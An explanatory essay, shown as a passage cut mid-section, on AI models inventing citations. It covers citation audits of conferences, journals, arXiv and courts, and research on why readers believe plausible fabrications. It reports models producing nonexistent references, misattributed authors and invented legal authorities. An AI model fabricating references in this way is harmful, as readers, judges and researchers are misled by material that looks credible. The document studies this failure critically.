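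Newer models don't always have a lower rate of unconfirmed citations. The rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many citations as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts. It may have been more selective about what it cited, which would lower its rate even without a better memory.

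Search helps but doesn't remove the problem. Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by older systems with search had apparently never existed. According to OpenAI's preprint, when a search fails, scoring that gives no credit for reporting the failure still rewards guessing.

As models improve, their remaining errors may become harder to spot. A better model makes fewer mistakes in whatever follows a pattern, so a larger share of its errors should be in arbitrary details such as page numbers, which look fine even when they are wrong. Naser's results complicate this a little. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest rates of unconfirmed citations but by far the largest shares of titles that only loosely resembled real work. A title like that may feel less familiar to a specialist than a near copy of a real one, but a near copy is easier to expose with a search because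 the real paper will probably come up. Naser didn't show the citations to readers, so we can't tell from the audit which kind fools more people.

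## Why readers take form and fit as signs of truth

Before language models, inventing a convincing reference took work. To make up a paper on joining the ureters to the intestine, someone had to know which surgeons write about the operation, which journals publish them and how those journals number their volumes. Anyone who knew that much could usually find a real paper more easily. People did cite papers that didn't exist, mostly because they misremembered a reference or copied a faulty one, but correct format and plausible details were still decent evidence that a paper was real.

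### What looking right is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

odds that an item is real, given that it looks right = odds beforehand × (share of real items that look right ÷ share of false items that look right)

Suppose that before language models, 99% of real references looked right and 10% of false ones did. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody seems to have measured the actual shares. Looking right would then multiply the odds that a reference was real by 99/10, or about ten. If models write all the false references and 99% of those look right, it multiplies the odds by one, so the reader learns nothing from how a reference looks.

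How much this matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of fabrications among all the items a reader meets. If one reference in 100 is false, the odds start at 99 to 1:

| Who produces the false references | False ones that look right | Odds multiplied by | False ones among all that look right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9.9 | 1 in 980 |
| Half people, half models | 54.5% | 1.8 | 1 in 180 |
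| Models | 99% | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The risk of trusting a reference that looks right is about ten times as high in the bottom row as in the top row, although false references are no more common there.

Looking wrong also stops being a useful sign. In the top row, 1% of real references and 90% of false ones look wrong, so a reference that looks wrong is false almost half the time. In the bottom row, it is false one time in 100, the same rate as for references overall.

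Readers who still trust tidy references aren't reasoning badly. Their habit was a good one, but the ratio that justified it has changed. A reference list doesn't show how its author compiled it, so readers can't easily tell which row of the table applies.

### Cover letters that no longer pick out good workers

Economists have measured a similar loss in job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job.

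On a platform where workers bid for jobs, before language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted how much effort a worker had put into the proposal, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once these models were widely used, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the people they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

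Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model was fitted to data from before language models, so these figures estimate what losing the signal would do by itself and don't measure how hiring changed.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a platform that gave some workers a tool that writes cover letters. The letters became more tailored, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers began to rely more on work histories. The data again came from Freelancer.com, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

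Tailoring is much like semantic plausibility, since a tailored letter contains details that suit the job. But employers find out when someone they hired doesn't deliver, and Cui and colleagues found a larger drop among experienced employers. Readers who believe an invented reference usually never find out that it was invented, so they have far fewer chances to learn that an old sign of quality has stopped working.

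### The presumption of truth

Most people reading a reference list don't weigh evidence as Bayes' rule describes, because it never occurs to them that a reference might not exist. Deception researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory around this habit. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) argues that people in ordinary communication believe what they hear, whether or not it is true, and consider deception only when something prompts them to.

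His favourite example is the research confederate, an assistant who poses as another participant in an experiment. The real participants almost never suspect anything, so almost none of them detect the deception. People do better when researchers ask them outright whether someone is lying, because the question prompts them to consider it.

But they don't do much better. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that, in a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies by Bond and DePaulo, people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, for an overall accuracy of 54%. They therefore believed 53% of the lies, nearly as many as the truths. By Bayes' rule, their verdict of "true" multiplies the odds of truth by only 61/53, or about 1.15.

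The theory grew out of a 1990 experiment in which McCornack and Levine warned people that they might hear lies. The warning made them less inclined to believe what they heard, but they still tended to believe it. Later work found that suspicion helps people catch lies but also makes them doubt more truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same. Similarly, trusting people believe more of what they hear but are no better or worse at telling lies from truths, according to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*.

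These results come mostly from experiments in which half the statements are lies, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Fabrications are much rarer in reference lists, so general suspicion mostly adds false alarms. Suppose a warning makes readers ten percentage points more likely to doubt any reference, real or invented. In a list of 100 with one fabrication, their chance of catching it would rise by ten percentage points, but they would also wrongly doubt about ten more real references.

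Levine says that all the major claims of truth-default theory have survived testing and replication. He is not a neutral judge, but hundreds of results, many from other researchers, support the finding that people recognise truths better than lies. The explanation is less settled. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival theory in which people reason in a Bayesian way from whatever information they have. The two theories make many of the same predictions, so the evidence often can't show which is right.

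A hallucinated reference also differs from a lie, which *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes requires an intent to deceive. An author who pastes in a chatbot's reference in good faith has nothing to hide, so the reader has even less reason to be suspicious. Levine's essay *Automated Trust* (2026) applies his theory to AI and begins with students who used hallucinated references, but it doesn't test whether the theory holds for them.

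Knowing that AI systems invent things doesn't always prompt people to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. A reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing invented quotations in a story about an AI agent. Both writers must have known about hallucinations. These are only anecdotes, and either writer may have been in a hurry.

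The presumption of truth doesn't depend on either kind of plausibility, so it can explain why even the reference by "Firstname Lastname and Others" was published. Plausibility still matters because a well-formed reference on the right subject lacks the flaws that could make a reader stop and think, such as a garbled date or a title on medieval beekeeping.

Levine is more optimistic about deliberate thought. He argues that outside the laboratory, people catch lies by considering whether a story is plausible, what the speaker's motives are and what they already know, and by checking facts. Judging plausibility is of little use against a plausible fabrication, and considering motives rarely helps when nobody meant to deceive, so readers are left with prior knowledge and fact-checking.

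### Ease of reading

A correctly formatted reference is easy to read because each field is where the reader expects it. Psychologists call this ease "fluency", and people seem to take it as a sign of truth.

In the founding experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that stood out, such as red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often. Since the colour of a sentence has nothing to do with where a city is, the difference must come from how easy the sentence was to read.

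The effect was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.13). Repetition has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies found that people rate statements as more true if they have met them before, with an average effect of d = 0.49. Some invented references spread from paper to paper, like the one that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, and a researcher who has seen one in several bibliographies may trust it more for that reason.

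People can learn to associate ease of processing with falseness instead of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, trained participants to do this and found that the usual link was harder to reverse when the training used repeated statements than when it used colour contrast. If training can reverse the habit, people may well have picked it up because easy statements usually were true. Fluency would then be another sign that used to work, and people could learn to stop relying on it if they found out when they had been wrong.

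Fluency mainly helps explain the effect of structural plausibility. Familiar vocabulary also makes a title easier to read, so fluency may explain a little of the effect of semantic plausibility. But none of these experiments used references, and in a published paper the real references have the same format as the fabricated ones, so fluency should make readers trust both. Fluency may matter even less in a uniformly formatted list if people respond mainly to changes in how easy something is to read. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes one such hypothesis, that a statement seems truest when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several difficult ones.

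Some researchers have extended the idea to AI text, with little direct evidence. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) describe a "fluency trap", in which a language model's text reads so smoothly that people take it for human writing. They had 154 people rate short news items written by humans and by several models, and collected 918 ratings. On average, people rated the human and model items about equally human and equally legitimate, with no significant difference on either scale.

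GPT-4's news items averaged 0.20 on a scale where lower means more human-seeming, well ahead of the next best model at 0.44. But Loth and colleagues didn't measure fluency, and they present their causal explanation as a hypothesis. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scored 0.47, so the ratings don't simply follow how advanced a model is. The ratings also measured how human these short items seemed, which is separate from whether they were accurate.

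### Wrong details that suit the topic

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know that Noah built it. Erickson and Mattson (1981) discovered this effect, now called the Moses illusion. In their first experiment, people missed the error 52% of the time on average across four such questions. The researchers also checked whether people knew the correct facts, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

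In a second experiment, the researchers turned the questions into statements and asked people to judge whether each was true. The error rate fell, but people still missed about 27% of the errors they had the knowledge to catch. Asking people to judge truth therefore seems to help a good deal, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. Other researchers have replicated the effect many times, and one experiment that offered incentives for correct answers found that it isn't due to a lack of motivation.

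The illusion depends on how closely the wrong detail resembles the right one, and it disappears if the question is about Nixon instead of Moses. *The Moses illusion* gives the best-supported explanation, which is that people first roughly compare the question with what they know, and inspect it carefully only if something seems off. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God, and both of their stories involve water, so "Moses" passes the rough comparison and people never inspect the question carefully.

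Similar names can have the same effect. People usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, even though they know he was a jazz musician. A reader might miss a wrong first name in a reference to a famous paper if the surname is right.

Semantic plausibility can make an error easy to miss. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy, but the paper is in his field, so even someone who knows who wrote it could overlook the mistake when reading quickly.

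The Moses illusion, however, applies only when the reader knows the correct answer. Most readers know nothing that conflicts with an invented urology paper, so they have no mismatch to overlook. The illusion therefore explains why specialists miss mistakes about famous work better than it explains why anyone believes in a wholly invented paper. It applies to quotations and loose factual claims at least as well as to references, because it doesn't depend on format.

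### What makes people trust an AI answer

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to fabricated references than the lies, geography and Bible stories used in the experiments above. In their study, 303 people each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw one citation or five. Some of those who saw citations got links to relevant web pages, and the rest got links taken at random from other people's questions.

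Answers with no citations averaged 7.73, those with one averaged 8.10 and those with five averaged 8.17. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to account for nearly all of the increase.

Ding and colleagues say that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. In their analysis, having citations added 0.39 points, but random citations reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving them about 0.13 points above no citations. They report no direct test of that difference. With about 1,060 ratings of answers without citations and 870 of answers with random ones, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

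The 0.27-point penalty is puzzling because a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one unless people checked it. Each citation appeared only as a number, and people saw the web address behind it only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. When people did check a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, which isn't low enough for a tenth of the answers to lower the group's average by 0.27. Part of the penalty is probably a chance difference between the groups. If so, an unchecked random citation should raise trust about as much as a relevant one.

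Checking seemed to remove the trust that random citations added, since people trusted answers whose random citations they had checked no more than answers with no citations. They also generally gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may not have made them more sceptical, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

A bare citation number has almost no format and no details, so this experiment doesn't fully test either kind of plausibility. It suggests that the mere presence of a citation reassures people. A full reference with an author, title and journal might reassure them more, but it would also give them more chances to notice an error.

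Explanations have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who had read its explanations. The model's confidence tracked its accuracy much better than the people's did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. Extra detail in an explanation probably convinces people for much the same reason that extra fields in a reference do.

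Having models state how sure they are would help with this only if their stated confidence were reliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which the confidence of current models exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Recalling an obscure reference is probably a hard task, so a model's stated confidence may be least reliable where a reader needs it most. References in a finished paper also have no confidence ratings for readers to check.

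### When fabrications are rare

Even people looking for something miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also occurs among experts. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that in an experiment, specialists missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was much more common among the cases. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that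 appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argue that people often do see the rare target but have already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer:

| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed | Tools missed per 1,000 images, no corrections |
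|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 50 |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 19 |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 6 |

When people could correct their own answers, the remaining differences were not significant, though ten people per group is too few to rule out a modest effect. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect remained even with this option.

A more recent explanation for why people miss rare targets is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the effect of rarity. Their rare targets appeared in 10% of displays, so it isn't clear that the same holds at 1% or below.

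All this may also apply to references, because fabrications are about as rare as the targets in medical screening. The *Lancet* audit found fabricated references in about one in 277 biomedical papers from 2026, or 3.6 per 1,000. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. A screening image also stays in view until the specialist moves on, as a page does for a reader, so neither misses a target just because it disappeared too quickly.

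But the comparison fails for casual inspection, because a casual reader isn't searching for fabrications. It fits reflection better, for example when an editor checks reference lists for invented entries. Even then, a tool in a suitcase looks different from a hairdryer, while a good fabrication may have no visible fault. Rarity can make an editor overlook a visible fault, but it can't explain why the editor accepts a reference that has none. No experiment seems to have varied how often fabricated references appear in a list and measured how many of them readers miss.

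If the effect carries over, people will miss a larger share of fabrications as models improve and fabrications become rarer. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions one test, on topics where scientists broadly agree, in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated. Readers would still be better off, because they would miss fewer fabrications in total. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the share of missed tools tripled as the tools became rarer, but the number missed per 1,000 images fell from 50 to 6.

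Practice might help people whose job is to check for fabrications. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in short periods when targets were common and telling people whether they had been right. An editor could do something similar with practice lists full of known fabrications, but the searchers in that experiment also raised more false alarms.

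## How often people miss fabrications, and whether plausibility is the reason

To measure how often people miss fabrications, we need to know how many they encountered and how many they caught. Experimenters know both numbers because they plant the falsehoods. Outside the laboratory, we usually don't have both. Audits of published papers find fabrications that everyone missed before publication, while court records mostly contain those that somebody caught.

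### When people know they are judging accuracy

The most direct experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer general-knowledge questions correctly, then write two false versions of each answer, a minor one with subtle falsehoods and a major one with obvious falsehoods. In one answer, white became pale violet in the minor version and neon green in the major one.

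Each of 419 people in the US saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of them also saw a warning with each answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The researchers counted a hallucination as detected if the person rated it 1 or 2:

| Kind of hallucination | Detected without warning | Detected with warning |
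|---|---|---|
| Minor | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major | 48.4% | 57.4% |

People without the warning did worse than chance on minor hallucinations, since random ratings would have detected 40%. But a rating of 3 meant "unsure" and counted as a miss, so they didn't necessarily believe the other 75%. Their average rating for minor hallucinations was 3.3, only slightly on the accurate side of "unsure".

The warning didn't make people noticeably more doubtful of correct answers, which averaged 3.98 without it and 4.00 with it. This is encouraging, because research on lies mostly finds that suspicion makes people doubt truths as well. But even people who saw the warning missed about two thirds of the minor hallucinations.

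The difference between minor and major hallucinations is decent evidence that plausibility affects detection, since both kinds answered the same questions. But the major versions also contained more false material, which gave people more chances to notice something wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote these falsehoods on request, and a model's accidental errors may be harder or easier to spot.

A follow-up tested whether search results help. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, had 560 people rate nine answers each, written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the third ran the searches themselves. These are the average ratings on the same five-point scale:

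| Kind of answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap between correct answers and minor hallucinations, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when the researchers supplied them and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Only people who ran their own searches became more confident in the correct answers.

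Still, about 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer to the question, and people kept rating minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale. This may be partly because a web page can answer a question correctly without mentioning the detail the model got wrong. This is less of a problem for references, because searching for a title usually shows whether the paper exists.

People who saw no search results rated both kinds of hallucination higher than people who saw no warning in the earlier experiment. The newer models may have written more convincing falsehoods, but the researchers also changed the prompts, so we can't tell from these two experiments whether the models were the reason.

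People are much better at spotting fabrications when they have just seen what the text describes. In Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, 27 people each looked at a picture for six seconds, read a model's description of it one word at a time, and said whether the description matched the picture. Half of the 120 sentences contained a hallucination. On average, people judged 84% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They caught between 86% and 91% of the hallucinations, depending on the type of error, which implies that they wrongly rejected about one in five accurate sentences.

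The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the participants' scalps. Hallucinated words that people caught produced stronger responses than accurate words, starting within about a tenth of a second. Responses to hallucinated words that people missed didn't detectably differ from responses to accurate words, although the study could have been too small to detect a slight difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent hallucinations don't trigger the mental process of checking facts. People may instead have missed these words because they hadn't taken in that part of the picture and so had nothing to compare the word with, however fluent the sentence was.

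In all three experiments, researchers asked people to judge whether something was true, so none measured casual inspection. Nahar and colleagues came closest in 2024, when they let people click "like", "dislike" or "share" before rating each answer. People disliked 10% of the correct answers, 28% of the minor hallucinations and 48% of the major ones. But after the first answer or two, participants knew they would be asked about accuracy.

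Someone skimming a reference list doesn't have that question in mind and probably misses more fabrications. They also usually have less information to judge by than people judging a statement about colours or a picture they have just seen.

### Fabrications that reached print

In audits of AI conferences, fabricated references are a tiny share of all references but appear in a noticeable share of papers. Russinovich and colleagues checked the final versions of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, and at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Likely hallucinated references usually made up less than 1% of the total, but some papers had five or more, and even award-winning papers contained them.

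Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of about five. GPTZero, for example, scanned 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers and reported confirmed hallucinations in 51.

| Audit | Papers from 2025 | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | About 5% with at least two likely hallucinated references |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language technology conferences | 2.6% with at least one |
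| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | 1.6% with at least one invalid reference |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS | 1.1% on the published list |

Differing definitions explain some of the spread. Russinovich and colleagues count a real title with the wrong authors as a fabrication, and Xu and colleagues include badly garbled references to real papers. GPTZero published only some of the hundreds it says it found.

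The audits are more consistent on the trend. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* reports three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Counts for whole archives differ from each other far more than the conference audits do. The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers as fabricated, about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, received 8,140 hallucinated citations in August 2025 alone, about twice the *Lancet* audit's total.

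Topaz and colleagues counted individual references that their system identified as fabricated, so they probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues inferred a total from the rise in unmatched references, so anything besides fabrication that has made references harder to match since 2022 would inflate their estimate. To reach their figure of 146,932 for 2025, they also assumed that the trend up to August continued until December. The true number could be anywhere between the two teams' figures.

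Most affected papers contain only a few fabrications. Zhao and colleagues found that the proportion of arXiv papers in which a small share of references (up to 10%) matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the proportion with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In the conference papers that Sakai and colleagues checked, the median reference list had 39 entries. A reader who checks a few random entries in a list that long will usually miss a single fabrication, even if they judge each entry correctly.

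### What moderators and journals caught

Zhao and colleagues also provide something close to a miss rate. ArXiv's moderators screen submissions before they appear, and the team had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, hallucinated citations were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations still got through moderation.

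If those two figures describe the same period, and rejected papers have reference lists of typical length, the papers that moderators rejected contained roughly 6% of all submitted references and 21% of the non-existent ones. The moderators weren't auditing references, so the difference probably arose because they were rejecting weak papers, which tend to contain more fabrications.

Journals caught an even smaller share. The team compared 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references, all from the biology server bioRxiv, with their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated citations. Journals probably caught at most the remaining 14.7%, because authors also cut references for other reasons when they revise.

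Hallucination rates were lowest in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and highest in the bottom tenth, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern, so more selective journals don't reliably do better. Better reviewing may explain the low rate in the top tenth, but so may more careful authors.

Organisers who look for fabrications can find them. USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 first-round submissions to its 2026 conference before review because they cited papers that don't exist.

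### Courts

In court, somebody usually has a reason to check the citations. Lawyers want to find weaknesses in the cases the other side cites, and a judge may have to rely on those cases in a ruling. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for example, the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find decisions cited against their client.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. We can't use it to work out how often people miss fabrications, because an invented case that nobody looks up never gets into the database.

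*Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, is unusual because a reader described how fabrications affected him. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle certain questions in the case. In a May 2025 order, he wrote that the authorities cited in a brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him. He looked them up to learn more and found that they didn't exist. By his account, he had nearly included them in a judicial order.

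About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities didn't exist. Wilner ordered the law firms responsible to pay about $31,000.

His account is a good example of semantic plausibility because the invented authorities suited the argument well enough to influence a professional reader. Their relevance also led to their discovery, since he looked them up out of interest, apparently without suspecting anything. He would have had less reason to look up an authority that seemed irrelevant. This is one person's account, in an order explaining a penalty, so it can't show how often judges have the same experience.

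Research papers offer less of this protection. A reviewer can follow most arguments without opening the cited papers, and many references only support undisputed background remarks.

### Did anybody look?

The two main explanations for how fabrications get through are that readers look at them and find them convincing, or that nobody looks. The survey by Xu and colleagues favours the second. It drew 94 valid responses from researchers, mostly in AI and computer security. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. With so few reviewers, either figure could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

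These answers might even overstate how much reviewers check. If 23% of reviewers check thoroughly and each paper has three independent reviewers, 54% of papers would have at least one thorough checker (1 − 0.77³). That reviewer would be very unlikely to miss an author called "Firstname Lastname".

People may exaggerate how careful they are. Xu and colleagues suspect this, because 86.7% reported verifying references while 41.5% admitted to copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. Or reviewers may take "checking the references" to mean something else, such as making sure the paper cites the right earlier work.

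Authors often don't check their references either. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for a well-known paper, "AugMix", in 16 conference papers. They traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review. The simplest explanation is that the authors copied the entry and never looked at it again, since anyone who compared it with the paper's first page would have seen the difference. The wrong title sounds natural, so plausibility may also have played a part.

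Authors who cite hallucinated references also tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues report that on arXiv, last authors on papers with such references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Larger teams also have lower rates of hallucinated references. Both results fit either explanation. Newcomers know less of the literature, so a plausible title may convince them more easily, but they may also use AI tools more or check less. Similarly, a larger team has more people who might recognise a fake or look for one.

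A third possibility is that reviewers notice a bad reference and let it pass. In the survey, 44% of respondents said they would check a suspicious reference privately or ignore it. A reviewer who sees a placeholder could reasonably assume that the authors will fill it in later. The NeurIPS organisers told Fortune (2026) that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and a reviewer who agrees has little reason to mention them.

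Reviewers may never have seen some of the fabrications. After a paper is accepted, its authors upload a final version, and the audit by Russinovich and colleagues used those final versions. Nobody knows how many of the fabrications first appeared in them.

### What each explanation predicts

If readers look but plausible fabrications mislead them, they should catch most fabrications with visible flaws, and the ones that reach print should be unusually convincing. If nobody looks, flawed and convincing fabrications should get through at almost the same rate. Detection should then depend on who runs a search or a piece of software, and hardly at all on how the item looks.

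Some made-up numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose that a person who examines a reference list catches 90% of the fabrications with visible flaws and 10% of the well-made ones. Suppose also that 10% of the fabrications in submitted papers have visible flaws:

| Reference lists that somebody examines | Flawed ones that get through | Well-made ones that get through | Flawed share of those published |
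|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 91% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 9.6% |

Ansari classes two of the 100 references on GPTZero's list as placeholders, which looks close to the top row. This is evidence that reviewers checked references, but only if about 10% of the fabrications in submitted papers had flaws that obvious. If only 2% did, we would expect two in 100 even if nobody checked. Authors presumably remove many of the worst fabrications before they submit, which would make the published ones look convincing even if no reviewer read any references.

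The two placeholders are therefore good evidence about the papers they appeared in, where apparently nobody looked at the references or nobody cared. They are much weaker evidence about the other 98 references, which might have got through whether or not anyone looked or cared.

Published references also have visible flaws other than placeholders. Sakai and colleagues found a 2025 paper containing a reference dated 2024 with the note "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024". Another reference lists the authors as "Y. Zhang and Others" and gives the suspiciously neat number arXiv:2402.12345. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 USENIX Security paper containing a reference to a nonexistent paper, with no authors listed. These examples make it harder to argue that reviewers examined most reference lists, but the audits don't report what share of published fabrications have such flaws.

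In experiments, people asked to judge accuracy detect obvious falsehoods about twice as often as subtle ones, so plausibility matters when somebody looks. But the survey and the visible flaws suggest that few people look at the references in research papers, which probably explains more of the misses there than plausibility does. This may be less true in court, where people have stronger reasons to read what the other side cites.

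Like Ansari's analysis, these audits don't compare the fabrications reviewers caught with those they missed, which would be the best way to separate the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues have material for a first attempt. They could mix the citations that disappeared between preprint and publication with those that stayed, and ask specialists to rate how convincing each one looks without knowing its group. If journals filter by appearance, the ones that disappeared should be rated less convincing.

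An experiment would be more conclusive. Researchers could plant fabricated references, some flawed and some well made, in manuscripts and send them to reviewers who had agreed in advance to take part in a study of peer review. They could then record how many reviewers opened the reference list, and how many of those reviewers still accepted each kind of reference.

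## What reflection can find in a single item

A reviewer who reads the reference list and considers whether each entry is real could notice flaws in some fabrications without searching. Most of these flaws result from the way models write. They differ in how much knowledge it takes to notice them and in how often real entries have them too.

### Fields that disagree

A model can learn the usual values of each field without learning which values go together. *Testing Our Foundations* gives a published example, a reference that credits Amber Arnold and three others with "K-12 Teacher Experiences from Online Professional Development for Teaching APCSA". It lists the paper on pages 974–980 of the 2023 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the main computing education conference. The title and conference are right, but other people wrote the paper, and no paper in those proceedings starts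 on page 974.

The fields of the reference conflict, but a reader can't tell without looking it up. Seven pages is a normal length for a conference paper, and only someone with the table of contents could know that page 974 is impossible.

Another reference in the same audit has a visible error. It gives the author of an apparently non-existent paper as "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", with "et al." in the middle of the name. Some reference software prints the same thing when a person types "et al." after the first name in an entry for a real paper, so the error doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. Most of the audit's 30 fabrications had more than one clue, but the audit doesn't report how many had one that a reader could see without searching.

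### Generic names and unfilled placeholders

Models tend to produce likely continuations, so an invented author may have a very common name. One reference on GPTZero's NeurIPS list credits John Smith and Jane Doe with an article on "avatar-based interaction in virtual environments". Americans use "Jane Doe" for a woman whose name they don't know, so the pair is a strong sign of fabrication. "J. Smith and A. Patel" is a much weaker sign, since many real researchers have those names. A slight excess of common surnames might show up across a thousand references, but it can't show whether a particular reference is invented.

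Placeholders are easier to spot. According to The Decoder, the references in Park and Cho's paper include the unfinished number "arXiv:2305.XXXX". A model may write this because drafts and templates in its training data contain similar text. People also leave placeholders in their own drafts, so a placeholder shows that nobody finished the entry, but the cited paper may still exist.

Placeholders should cause few false alarms because they are rare in published references, but they are also rare in fabrications. Ansari used the placeholder category for only six of the 100 references, twice as the main fault and four times as the secondary one, so a reader who looked only for placeholders would have missed the other 94.

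### Typical details where real work is particular

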